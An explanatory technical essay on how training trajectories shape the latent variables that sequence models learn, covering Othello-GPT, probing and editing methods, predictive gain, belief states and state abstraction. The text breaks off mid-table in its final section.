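# How the distribution of training trajectories determines which latent variables a model learns

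## Trajectories, latent variables and how to tell that a model represents one

Many machine-learning systems learn from recorded behaviour, such as the moves of past games, taxi routes, the logs of software agents and human-written text. A trajectory is one such recording. It consists of a sequence of actions, sometimes with the accompanying observations and rewards. It leaves out much of what influenced those actions, and researchers call these missing quantities latent variables. For example, a list of chess moves doesn't record the board positions or the players' skill, though both influenced every move.

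A neural network trained only on visible actions can still encode information about some latent variables. Which ones it encodes depends partly on the distribution of training trajectories, meaning whose behaviour the data record, how well those agents acted and in what range of situations. The network may learn only the variables that help it imitate those agents, and miss others that matter for reaching a goal.

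### A list of Othello moves

The board game Othello is a convenient example because its rules are short. Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, the four centre squares. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

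Suppose a recorded game begins F5, D6. Black's disc on F5 traps the white disc on E5, which turns black. White's disc on D6 then traps the black disc on D5, which turns white. Black now has five legal replies: C3, C4, C5, C6 and C7. Working them out requires knowing the colours of all six discs on the board, but the record contains only the names of the two tiles played. It doesn't include the colour change on D5 or who was playing.

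In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of this kind. Their network, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can put a disc. Given the moves so far, it outputs a probability for each token, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next move. Language models train on the same objective, called next-token prediction, with pieces of words in place of tiles. Li and colleagues supplied no rules and no board, so the network had to learn even which tiles are neighbours from the lists.

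The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions. Li and colleagues used two datasets with different behaviour policies. One holds about 140,000 championship games between human experts, and the other holds some 20 million games of random legal moves. According to *Learning from the Test* (2026), behaviour policies elsewhere range from random exploration and hand-written rules to experts and previously trained agents.

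### Where learners get their data

In imitation learning, a model trains to reproduce recorded actions. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. Othello-GPT does this, with the move list in place of the situation. The objective does not distinguish good moves from bad ones, so, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, behaviour cloning assumes that an expert produced the data.

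Offline reinforcement learning adds rewards. The learner gets a fixed dataset of steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. It must find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much total reward as possible once it is in use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) stresses that the policy has to come entirely from that dataset. For Othello, one could attach the final result to each move list. The learner could then favour moves that led to wins, and might play better than the people it learned from. The difficulty is that the data don't show what would have followed the moves that nobody played, and the learner cannot try them.

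Online reinforcement learning removes that restriction. The program plays, observes the result and adjusts its policy, then uses the adjusted policy to produce the next batch of data. It can test a doubtful move by playing one game. In robotics, driving or healthcare, though, a trial can be expensive or dangerous, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this as a main reason for working from stored data instead.

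### The world, the actor and the recording

Some latent variables describe the state of the world, such as the board position in chess, which determines the legal moves regardless of who is playing. The position is an unusually clear example because the moves determine it exactly and a short program can compute it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built on ten million chess games, uses this to compare a network's estimate of the position with the true one. Different move orders can lead to the same position, so the position also leaves out parts of the history that no longer affect which moves are legal.

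Other variables, such as skill or aim, describe the actor. Two players of unequal strength in the same position have the same legal moves but are likely to choose different ones. The list of moves gives evidence about a player's skill, and more of it as the game goes on, but no program can compute that skill from twenty moves.

The third kind comes from how the games were recorded: which website they came from, what format they are in, and which games somebody filtered out. These variables can affect a model even though they have nothing to do with the game itself. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess models on datasets that excluded games longer than 150 moves. Past that length, many of the models suddenly became extremely unreliable, although the rules of chess don't change there. Part of the cause is probably that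 networks of this type learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and the codes beyond the cap were never trained.

### Reading a variable out of the activations

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, borrows three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for deciding whether a model represents a property, such as the state of the board. The network's internal activity must carry information about the property. The network must use that information for its task. And it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activity to misrepresent the property, because this lets a representation explain errors as well as successes.

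Researchers use probes to test the information criterion. As Othello-GPT processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces a vector of 512 numbers, called activations, for each move. A probe is a small classifier trained afterwards to predict a variable from these activations, usually with the network itself frozen. Here it predicts whether each tile is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation vector, *W* and *b* are the probe's weights, and softmax turns three scores into probabilities. Training it in effect means searching for directions in the 512-dimensional space that separate the three cases. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can read variables that are encoded in more complicated ways.

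With this extra power, a probe could recover the moves from the activations and work out the board by itself, so its accuracy would reflect its own computation rather than what the network represents. The usual control is to train the same probe on a network with random, untrained weights, whose activations still carry some information about the input. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes got 1.7% of tiles wrong at the best layer of the trained network, against about 25% for the untrained one. The gap between these error rates is more informative than the 1.7% alone.

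*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, describes a second control. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference, called selectivity, is small, the probe's accuracy on the real labels may be due to its own capacity. Another approach weighs the probe's accuracy against its complexity, so a variable scores higher when a simpler probe can extract it.

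Low probe accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the probe may have been trained with the wrong labels. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes trained with the labels "black" and "white" misclassified more than a fifth of tiles, which made it look as if the network had no simple code for the board. A linear probe trained with "mine" and "theirs" reads the board almost perfectly.

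### Editing the activations

Harding's second criterion calls for an experiment. If the network uses its information about D5, then changing that information should change its moves in a predictable way. The most basic edit, which *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) sets out, adds the probe's direction for the desired tile state to the activations:

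*h′* = *h* + *α* *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here *w* is the direction for, for example, "D5 is black", and *α* sets the strength of the edit. The experimenter then lets the network finish its computation and compares its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, so they had no single direction to add. Instead, they changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this at each later layer so that the original position did not reappear. The average number of errors against the altered board, counting both wrongly predicted and wrongly omitted moves, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. Such an edit also bears on the third criterion, because it introduces a false board and the network predicts moves as though that board were true.

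In one common variant, researchers project out the component of the activations along *w* and see whether performance drops. If it does not, the network may still be using the variable, because it can hold a second copy elsewhere. In the other, they replace the activations with those from a run on a different input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that each inserted value is then one that the network really produces for some input, which an arbitrary push along *w* does not guarantee.

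Swapping part of one natural activation for part of another can still create a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example in which the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also measures such departures for three popular editing methods and constructs small examples in which the unnatural state activates an otherwise inactive pathway and produces the output the experimenter hoped for. A successful edit is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model uses the variable, and the evidence is more trustworthy when the edit disturbs the activations less.

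### Tests that use no probe

One can also test a model by its behaviour alone, for example by measuring how often its preferred move is legal. Memorised games could inflate that figure, so Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on the remaining games still made almost no illegal predictions in testing.

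A model can have a high average rate of legal moves on ordinary games and still choose illegal moves after some sequences. Balogh and Jelasity use a stricter standard, soundness, which requires the model to choose a legal move after every legal sequence that allows one. Nobody can check every sequence, so they use an adversary to search for a counterexample. The adversary picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Models that chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games still failed against this adversary.

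A different test starts from two move orders that end in the same position. A model that tracks the position should assign high probability to the same continuations after either. Behavioural failures of this sort show that something is wrong but not where. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue this in *World Modeling in Transformers* for a network trained on taxi routes, which can make an illegal turn either because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its location on a correct map.

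### Decodable, used, reliably used

A variable is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is used if the network's output depends on it. It is used reliably if that dependence stays correct in situations unlike those in the training data. Papers often treat evidence that a variable is decodable as evidence that it is used, and sometimes as evidence that it is used reliably.

The first step fails because the probe and the model are trained separately, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as a main limitation of the method. A probe can learn to use any trace of the variable, including a by-product of earlier processing that no later layer reads, or something merely correlated with the variable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in an image model they trained to count shapes. They probed the activations at the shapes'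 locations. In the final layers, the probes predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations between images left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but inserting activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment used only 20 pairs of images, but a mismatch in both directions is hard to explain by a weak probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split within single probes. Deleting the features that the probe and model shared flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe used. Balogh and Jelasity found a similar gap for board positions, where most of their chess models made little use of the board that a probe could read.

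A model can use a variable unreliably because of how it stores that variable. Many researchers think that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Activity along one of these directions registers faintly along others, which is called interference. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that the codes for 4,516 Manhattan intersections were concentrated in a small subspace, with 244 dimensions holding 90% of their variation.

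That network has an accurate street map, and edits confirm that it uses the map to choose turns. It still makes illegal turns on long routes when it is far from the destination, because the signal for the true intersection weakens there and the codes for wrong ones interfere. Probes and edits on ordinary routes would have missed this failure. To show that a model uses a variable reliably, researchers have to test it in situations where the training data were sparse.

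## What the prediction loss rewards a model for tracking

A next-token model lowers its loss only by giving more probability to the next entry in the record. Whether training pushes it to track a variable, such as a board position, a lock or a player's skill, therefore depends on how much that variable helps predict later entries, which we can calculate using probability theory.

### The actor's part and the world's part

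Each step of a trajectory has two parts. The actor chooses an action *aₜ* in light of the history *hₜ*, and the environment responds with an observation *oₜ*. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, write the probability of one such step as a product of two factors. Multiplying over all steps gives the probability of the trajectory:

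*P*(trajectory) = ∏ₜ π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) · *P*(*oₜ* | *hₜ*, *aₜ*)

Here π is the behaviour policy. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum of terms for the actor's choices and terms for the environment's responses. A model trained on both kinds of entry has to predict both.

An Othello move list contains only actions. The model must then predict each action from the earlier ones, and the missing observations enter as an average over everything that might have happened:

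*P*(*aₜ* | *a*₍<ₜ₎) = Σ *P*(*o*₍<ₜ₎ | *a*₍<ₜ₎) · π(*aₜ* | *a*₍<ₜ₎, *o*₍<ₜ₎)

The sum runs over the possible sequences of earlier observations. The environment no longer has its own terms in the loss, and it matters only because π depends on those observations. If the actor ignores them, π is the same throughout the sum, the other factors add up to 1, and the environment drops out. A model would then learn nothing about the world, however much of this data it was trained on. In Othello, the move lists contain information about the board because players make only legal moves.

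### Predictive gain

The lowest average loss a model can reach is the entropy of the next action, given the information the model uses. Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Let *A* be the next action, *F* the features of the history that the model already uses, and *Z* a variable it might also track. The predictive gain of *Z* is

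*I*(*A*; *Z* | *F*) = *H*(*A* | *F*) − *H*(*A* | *F*, *Z*)

This is the number of bits per action that the model could save by also using *Z*. The *F* is essential because a chess position follows from the moves, so a model that could make full use of the move list would gain nothing from also being given the board. The gain is positive only for a model that has not yet computed the position.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem in the study of probes. By the standard measure, an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text, although hardly anyone could extract it without the key. The paper therefore replaces each entropy in the formula with the lowest loss that a limited family of models, such as linear probes, can achieve. The same subtraction then measures how much usable information a representation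 adds.

A room with two exits gives an example of predictive gain. One exit is a door that is locked half the time, and earlier events in the record reveal whether it is locked. The other is a window that always works. *Z* is the state of the lock, *F* contains no information about it, and the record includes one choice of exit.

Someone who always takes the window is predictable with or without *Z*, so the gain is 0 bits. Someone who picks uniformly among the exits that work takes the door a quarter of the time, so the entropy of that choice is 0.811 bits without *Z*. With *Z*, the choice is certain when the door is locked and a fair coin toss when it is open, which averages 0.5 bits, so the gain is 0.311 bits. Someone who takes the door whenever it is open is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss without *Z* and fully predictable with it, so the gain is 1 bit.

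Another actor tosses a coin to choose between the door and the window, without checking the lock. The choice has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not we condition on *Z*, so the gain from tracking *Z* is 0.

Two of these people act at random, and tracking the lock reduces the prediction loss by 0.311 bits for one and by nothing for the other. The other two follow a fixed rule that gets them out every time, and the reduction is 1 bit for one and nothing for the other. Tracking a variable reduces the loss only if the behaviour depends on that variable, whether the behaviour is random or expert.

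### Recording the outcomes

When the record includes observations, the loss again includes the environment's terms. Suppose the record also includes whether the chosen exit opened. Once the model has seen the action, tracking the lock reduces the expected loss on this outcome *O* by *I*(*O*; *Z* | *A*, *F*).

| Actor | How often they choose the door | Gain for the action (bits) | Gain for the outcome (bits) |
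|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the window | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Picks uniformly among exits that work | 25% | 0.311 | 0 |
| Takes the door whenever it is open | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin without checking | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

The coin-tosser is now the only one whose outcomes reward a model for tracking the lock. The others never try a locked door, so the exit they choose always opens, and a model can predict this without tracking the lock. When agents act competently, their actions can therefore carry information about the world that their outcomes don't.

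The lock can also affect the coin-tosser's actions one step later. If they climb out of the window after finding the door locked, and the record includes that second move, knowing whether the door is locked gives 0.5 bits of information about what comes after the first choice.

### Predictive equivalence and belief states

The loss includes every step, so a variable that doesn't help predict the next entry may still matter for predicting a later one. Two histories are predictively equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after either one. A perfect predictor can treat equivalent histories as the same, but it must distinguish other histories by the time their next-entry predictions differ.

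Whether two histories are equivalent depends on which continuations count. Baltieri and colleagues compare counting what the environment would do under any sequence of actions with counting only the sequences that this actor and this environment produce together. For someone planning to use the door, a history that shows it locked differs from one that shows it open, but the two are equivalent in the records of the person who always takes the window.

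Their own example shows how much the two can differ. An environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, another holds it fixed, and after either action the environment gives a noisy reading of the bit. Repeated holds provide more and more evidence about the bit, so a model that covers every possible action sequence needs infinitely many states. But if a simple controller chooses the actions and resets the bit after at most two holds, five states are enough to predict everything the controller and environment will do. A model could learn those five states and predict the records, including the outcomes, as well as possible, yet have no way to handle a longer series of holds.

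When the hidden part of a process has a known set of states, belief states give predictive equivalence a concrete form. In a hidden Markov model, the process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can keep a list η of how likely each hidden state is. This list is the belief state. After each token *x*, Bayes' rule updates it:

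η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two tokens are 0, 1, the random bit must come next. If they are 1, 0, the process is equally likely to be about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In both cases, the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the first two were 0, 1, and is 1 with probability ¾ if they were 1, 0. A model that merged these histories would have no extra loss on the next token but would have higher loss on the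 one after, unless it could go back and separate them.

### Transformers trained on known hidden processes

Researchers can compute the correct belief state for such processes exactly, so they can check whether a trained network contains it. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two such processes and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the belief states.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach form a fractal. The regression found a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations containing the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs across inputs and refitted the regression, the fractal collapsed to a point in the centre of the triangle.

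The fractal is weak evidence that the model tracks more than the next token. In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief through a linear formula, so the fractal could be read from the last layer of any good next-token predictor. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, so it can distinguish a model that tracks beliefs from one that tracks only the next token. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the true beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). The beliefs were readable only from the activations of all layers together, which makes sense because the last layer needs to keep only what the next token depends on.

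The world usually has many parts that change at once, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested how transformers represent such systems. They ran five three-state processes in parallel and merged the five symbols from each step into a single token, with a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data showed that the tokens had parts. Beliefs about the joint state vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A model that keeps a separate belief for each process needs only 5 × 2 = 10, and it loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the observed tokens.

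Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. In this factored representation, each process had its own roughly two-dimensional subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. Larger models also tended toward the factored representation, even though their 480 dimensions were more than enough for the joint one.

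An actor and its environment are a special case of two processes that respond to each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two simulated agents that each took the other's output as input. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. Such edits did not work well for some other processes.

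They also hid one agent's outputs, using a different pair of agents. The ideal observer needs 8 dimensions when both sides are visible, but about 22 when one is missing, because uncertainty about one agent becomes entangled with uncertainty about the other. The number of dimensions in the trained networks also rose, from 16 on average to 27. Leaving observations out of a record removes their terms from the loss, and can also make the remaining entries harder to predict well.

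All of these networks were small and trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available language models trained on ordinary data. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes, most of which they had designed themselves so that the models would not have seen them. The best linear probes recovered the belief states with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing a different belief into the activations at the last ten positions shifted the predictions towards those implied by that belief, but writing in a random belief did not.

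The controls suggest a weaker result than the fits do. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with no long-range structure, so part of the high *R*² comes from general features of the activations. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained clearly more information about the belief than next-token probabilities could provide. It remains open whether the models use this extra information for later predictions. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the method to data closer to ordinary text and reports a linearly readable belief about a variable hidden in prose.

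### From gain to representation

These experiments suggest that if *Z* has a positive predictive gain, training should lead the model to represent *Z* explicitly, because ignoring *Z* increases the loss by that gain, measured in bits. This follows only under four conditions, any of which can fail: the model has enough capacity, trains for long enough, finds no easier substitute for *Z*, and stores *Z* in a form that a simple probe can read.

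A model's capacity includes computation as well as memory. Suppose a strong cryptographic function of earlier events decides whether the door is locked. The history then determines *Z*, and the gain may be a full bit, but no feasible network could compute *Z*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) builds a theory of information around such limits. It measures the structure that a learner with bounded computation can extract from data, separately from what looks random to that learner. Limited computation can also lead a network to represent useful variables that the process generating the data never used. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by a few fixed rules, an observer with unlimited computation could simulate every cell, but a limited observer does better to learn about the moving shapes that emerge, which appear nowhere in the rules.

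Limited memory is less of an obstacle when the world splits into nearly independent parts, because transformers readily factor their beliefs into separate beliefs about each part. This tendency means that the length of training can affect which variables a model tracks. Shai and colleagues also replaced some of the tokens in their five-part data with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and separate beliefs no longer suffice for the best predictions. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded to capture the correlations only later, so an early examination would have missed variables that improve prediction. With little noise, they stayed close to the factored form throughout.

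How often a variable matters also affects how quickly a model learns it. If people choose an exit only once in every 1,000 recorded steps, reducing the loss by 1 bit per choice lowers the average loss by only 0.001 bits per step. The model will probably learn to make larger improvements first.

A simpler substitute can shrink the gain from learning *Z* before the model learns it. Suppose a rule of thumb guesses the lock correctly 90% of the time. For the person who takes the door whenever it is open, the rule reduces the remaining gain from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. In a board game, the remaining gain can be far smaller. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. Consider a model that ignores earlier moves and always gives each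 column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, it still proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. If the players choose at random among the open columns, knowing the board does not reduce the loss until the first column fills.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model recovers the rules of such a world if and only if, after every legal sequence, it allows all the legal next tokens and no others. No substitute for the rules can meet that standard, which is much stricter than requiring a high average rate of legal moves.

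The loss gives the least reason to expect a model to represent latent variables in a readable form, because it constrains the model's predictions but not how the model computes them. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts the process with the two random bits, yet a linear probe cannot read the belief states from it. Ordinary training did produce a linear code for the same process, so the linearity is an empirical finding about trained networks and does not follow from the theory of prediction.

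*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers and recurrent networks trained on the same data, random walks on a grid that must end at a given point after 20 steps. Both architectures reached the lowest possible loss. In the transformers, position and elapsed time accounted for 86–99% of the variation in the activations just after the first attention layer. Linear probes could recover the same quantities from the recurrent networks, but there they were mixed with a lot of other information.

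The transformers also kept some information that they did not need to predict the next step. In one version, obstacles gave the walker the same next-step probabilities at three different points, but the activations still distinguished the points. This happened because attention averaged the moves so far, and that average gives the walker's position with little extra computation. A model may therefore still represent a variable that does not improve its next-step predictions.

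### Training a model to predict its own next state

The prediction loss may only weakly reward a transformer for tracking a variable at every step, even if that variable matters later. A recurrent network has to carry the state of the lock in its memory until the actor reaches the exits, but a transformer can work it out at that point from the earlier tokens.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a reason. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network that receives the transformer's final-layer activations *hₜ* and the next token *xₜ₊₁* and has to predict the next activations, *hₜ₊₁*. The total loss is

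*L* = *L*(next token) + λ₁*L*(next activations) + λ₂*L*(agreement)

The second term penalises the distance between predicted and actual activations. The third compares the token probabilities that the two imply, and the λs weight the terms. The small network is needed only during training.

They prove that if the token predictions and the updates are both exact, *hₜ* must be a belief state in a broad sense, meaning a summary that predicts the whole future as well as the complete history does. *hₜ* gives the probabilities of the next token, and together with that token it determines *hₜ₊₁*, which gives the probabilities of the token after it, and so on. Anything in the history that affects a later token must therefore already be in *hₜ*. The theorem doesn't require the summary to be compact, since the complete history would also qualify, but predicting the next activations with a small network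 favours simpler summaries.

The benefit was large on puzzles that require looking ahead. In Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% with ordinary training to 54.8% when the model predicted one step of activations ahead, and to 58.7% with eight steps. Much of this gain may come from predicting further ahead in any form, because a rival method that directly predicts eight extra tokens reached 57.3%. Models trained on taxi routes also formed more consistent street maps. The effect on general language was slight. In the best setting, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average benchmark accuracy rose from 58.82% to 59.21%, while its next-token predictions became a little worse.

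The added terms strengthen the incentive to track the variables that later entries in the record depend on, but they don't change which variables those are. In the logs of the person who always takes the window, no later entry depends on the lock, so a model could keep no information about the lock and still satisfy both conditions of the theorem.

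## World variables, goal-relevant variables and imitation-relevant variables

The lock in the room with two exits matters to someone who wants to use the door, but a model doesn't need to know about it to predict the person who always leaves by the window. So we have to say what a variable matters for. Reinforcement-learning researchers do this by grouping situations that a learner could treat as the same, and they call the grouping a state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the many existing versions into five types in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*.

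### Rules for merging states

In a Markov decision process (MDP), taking action *a* in state *s* earns an expected reward *R*(*s*, *a*) and leads to each next state with a fixed probability. An abstraction φ sorts the states into groups, merging *s*₁ and *s*₂ when φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂). A variable is relevant under a merging rule if the rule sometimes forbids merging two states that differ only in that variable.

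World variables come from merging states that share dynamics and rewards. For every action *a* and every group *z*, merged states must satisfy

*R*(*s*₁, *a*) = *R*(*s*₂, *a*) and *P*(*z* | *s*₁, *a*) = *P*(*z* | *s*₂, *a*)

where *P*(*z* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of landing anywhere in group *z*. No actor appears in this rule, which researchers call model-irrelevance or bisimulation. The reward serves as an anchor. Without one, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations*, an abstraction could put every state into a single group and still satisfy the condition on dynamics. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses observations as the anchor instead. That fits the idea of a world variable better, because rewards change with the goal and the workings of the world don't.

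Goal-relevant variables come from merging states that share optimal action values:

*Q*\*(*s*₁, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*₂, *a*) for every *a*

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *T* gives the probability of each next state *s*′, the maximum is over the next action *a*′, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A new goal means a new *R*, and so possibly a different list of goal-relevant variables.

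Imitation-relevant variables come from merging states in which the recorded actor behaves alike:

π(*a* | *s*₁) = π(*a* | *s*₂) for every *a*

This formula covers only the next action. To predict whole trajectories, a model must also separate states that lead to different behaviour later, as predictive equivalence does. None of the five types of state abstraction in the 2006 theory covers a recorded actor who may play badly. The nearest type merges states that share an optimal action, π\*(*s*₁) = π\*(*s*₂).

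Suppose that getting out of the room earns 1 point and trying a locked door loses 0.1, with no discount for delay. Taking the window is worth 1, and trying the door is worth 1 if it is unlocked and 0.9 if it is locked. The lock is a world variable, and it is goal-relevant because the value of trying the door depends on it. But one can act optimally without knowing about the lock, since taking the window is optimal either way. The lock isn't imitation-relevant for the person who always takes the window.

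### Which merging is coarser

One abstraction is coarser than another if it merges all the states the other merges, and possibly more. Merging by dynamics and rewards is the finest of the standard rules, merging by action values is coarser, and merging by optimal action is coarser still. Ni and colleagues extend this ordering from states to histories, which are what a sequence model receives.

Merged states have the same *Q*\*, which can be proved by induction. One can compute *Q*\* by setting all values to 0 and repeatedly applying the equation above, so merged states start with equal values. If they still have equal values after some number of rounds, then all the states in a group have the same best value. Merged states also have the same rewards and the same chance of reaching each group, so their values are equal after the next round too, and therefore in the limit. States with the same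 *Q*\* also have the same optimal action, provided that ties are always broken the same way, but states with the same optimal action can have different *Q*\*, as in the room example.

Merging states that share an optimal action discards information that a learner may need later. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe a small grid world whose states include a position, a colour and a counter. The horizontal position alone determines the best action, but the action values also depend on the vertical position and the colour. Planning with only the horizontal position produces a suboptimal policy. A model that keeps only the information needed to copy optimal actions could therefore be unable to work out those actions for itself.

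Merging states by recorded behaviour has no fixed place in this order. If the actor plays optimally and breaks ties consistently, this is the same as merging by optimal action. If the actor's choices depend only on the action values, it is at least as coarse as merging by those values. But an actor can also respond to something that affects neither dynamics nor rewards. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a policy may act differently in states that are identical in both respects. In that case, neither merging by behaviour nor merging by action values is coarser than the other.

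Castro's *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) introduces on-policy bisimulation, which merges states if the actor can expect the same reward and the same distribution over next groups. Because it averages over the actor's choices, it can merge two states in which the actor does different things with equal success, even though an imitator has to tell them apart.

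Exact equality is also too strict for most real tasks. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that no states can be merged under exact equality if no two situations are exactly alike, and they study merging states that are nearly the same. Relevance then becomes a matter of degree. Goal-relevance is measured in reward and imitation-relevance in bits, and a variable can score high on one measure and low on the other.

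### Four hard cases

Suppose a warehouse robot works on a floor with an open stairwell at the far end, which a barrier sometimes closes off. The barrier's position is goal-relevant because it determines whether driving that way is harmless or ruinous. The expert drivers who produced the training records never had a reason to go there, so none of their actions depend on the barrier. Training a model to imitate those actions therefore doesn't reward it for tracking the barrier.

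If the drivers do pass the stairwell, and steer well clear of it only when the barrier is down, then the barrier affects the record. If the barrier is down in every record, the data include the detour, but a model can learn it as part of the usual route without representing the reason for it. That model would keep making the detour after somebody had put the barrier up.

A harmless habit can make a variable relevant to imitation but not to the goal. Suppose that someone leaving a room alternates between the door and the window whenever both work. The exit they used last doesn't affect the room or the value of either exit, but it determines their next choice. Knowing it saves one bit in predicting each choice. A model trained to imitate this person should therefore learn the variable, even though a planner with perfect knowledge of the room could ignore it.

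Other experts act on information that is missing from the record. Suppose a colleague tells the expert by phone whether the door is locked, and the expert takes the door if it is unlocked and the window otherwise. The lock is both goal-relevant and imitation-relevant, but the model cannot recover its state from the history, so the best it can do, as with any missing observation, is average over the possibilities. A model that samples its actions from this average takes the door half the time and finds it locked on half of those attempts. It scores 0.975 on average, while someone who knew nothing about the lock could score 1 by always choosing the window. In the records, an expert heads for the door only when it is unlocked. If the model generates that action itself and then reads it back as part of the history, it will treat the door as unlocked, even though its own choice carried no information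 about the lock.

In the last case, the expert is sometimes wrong about whether the door is locked. A sign on the door says "open" or "locked" and is right 90% of the time. The expert always believes the sign, so it takes the door if the sign says "open" and the window if it says "locked". Earlier events in the record reveal both what the sign says and whether the door is actually locked.

| What the model tracks | Gain for predicting the action (bits) |
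|---|---|
| The sign only | 1 |
| The true state of the lock only | 0.531 |
| The true state, in addition to the sign | 0 |

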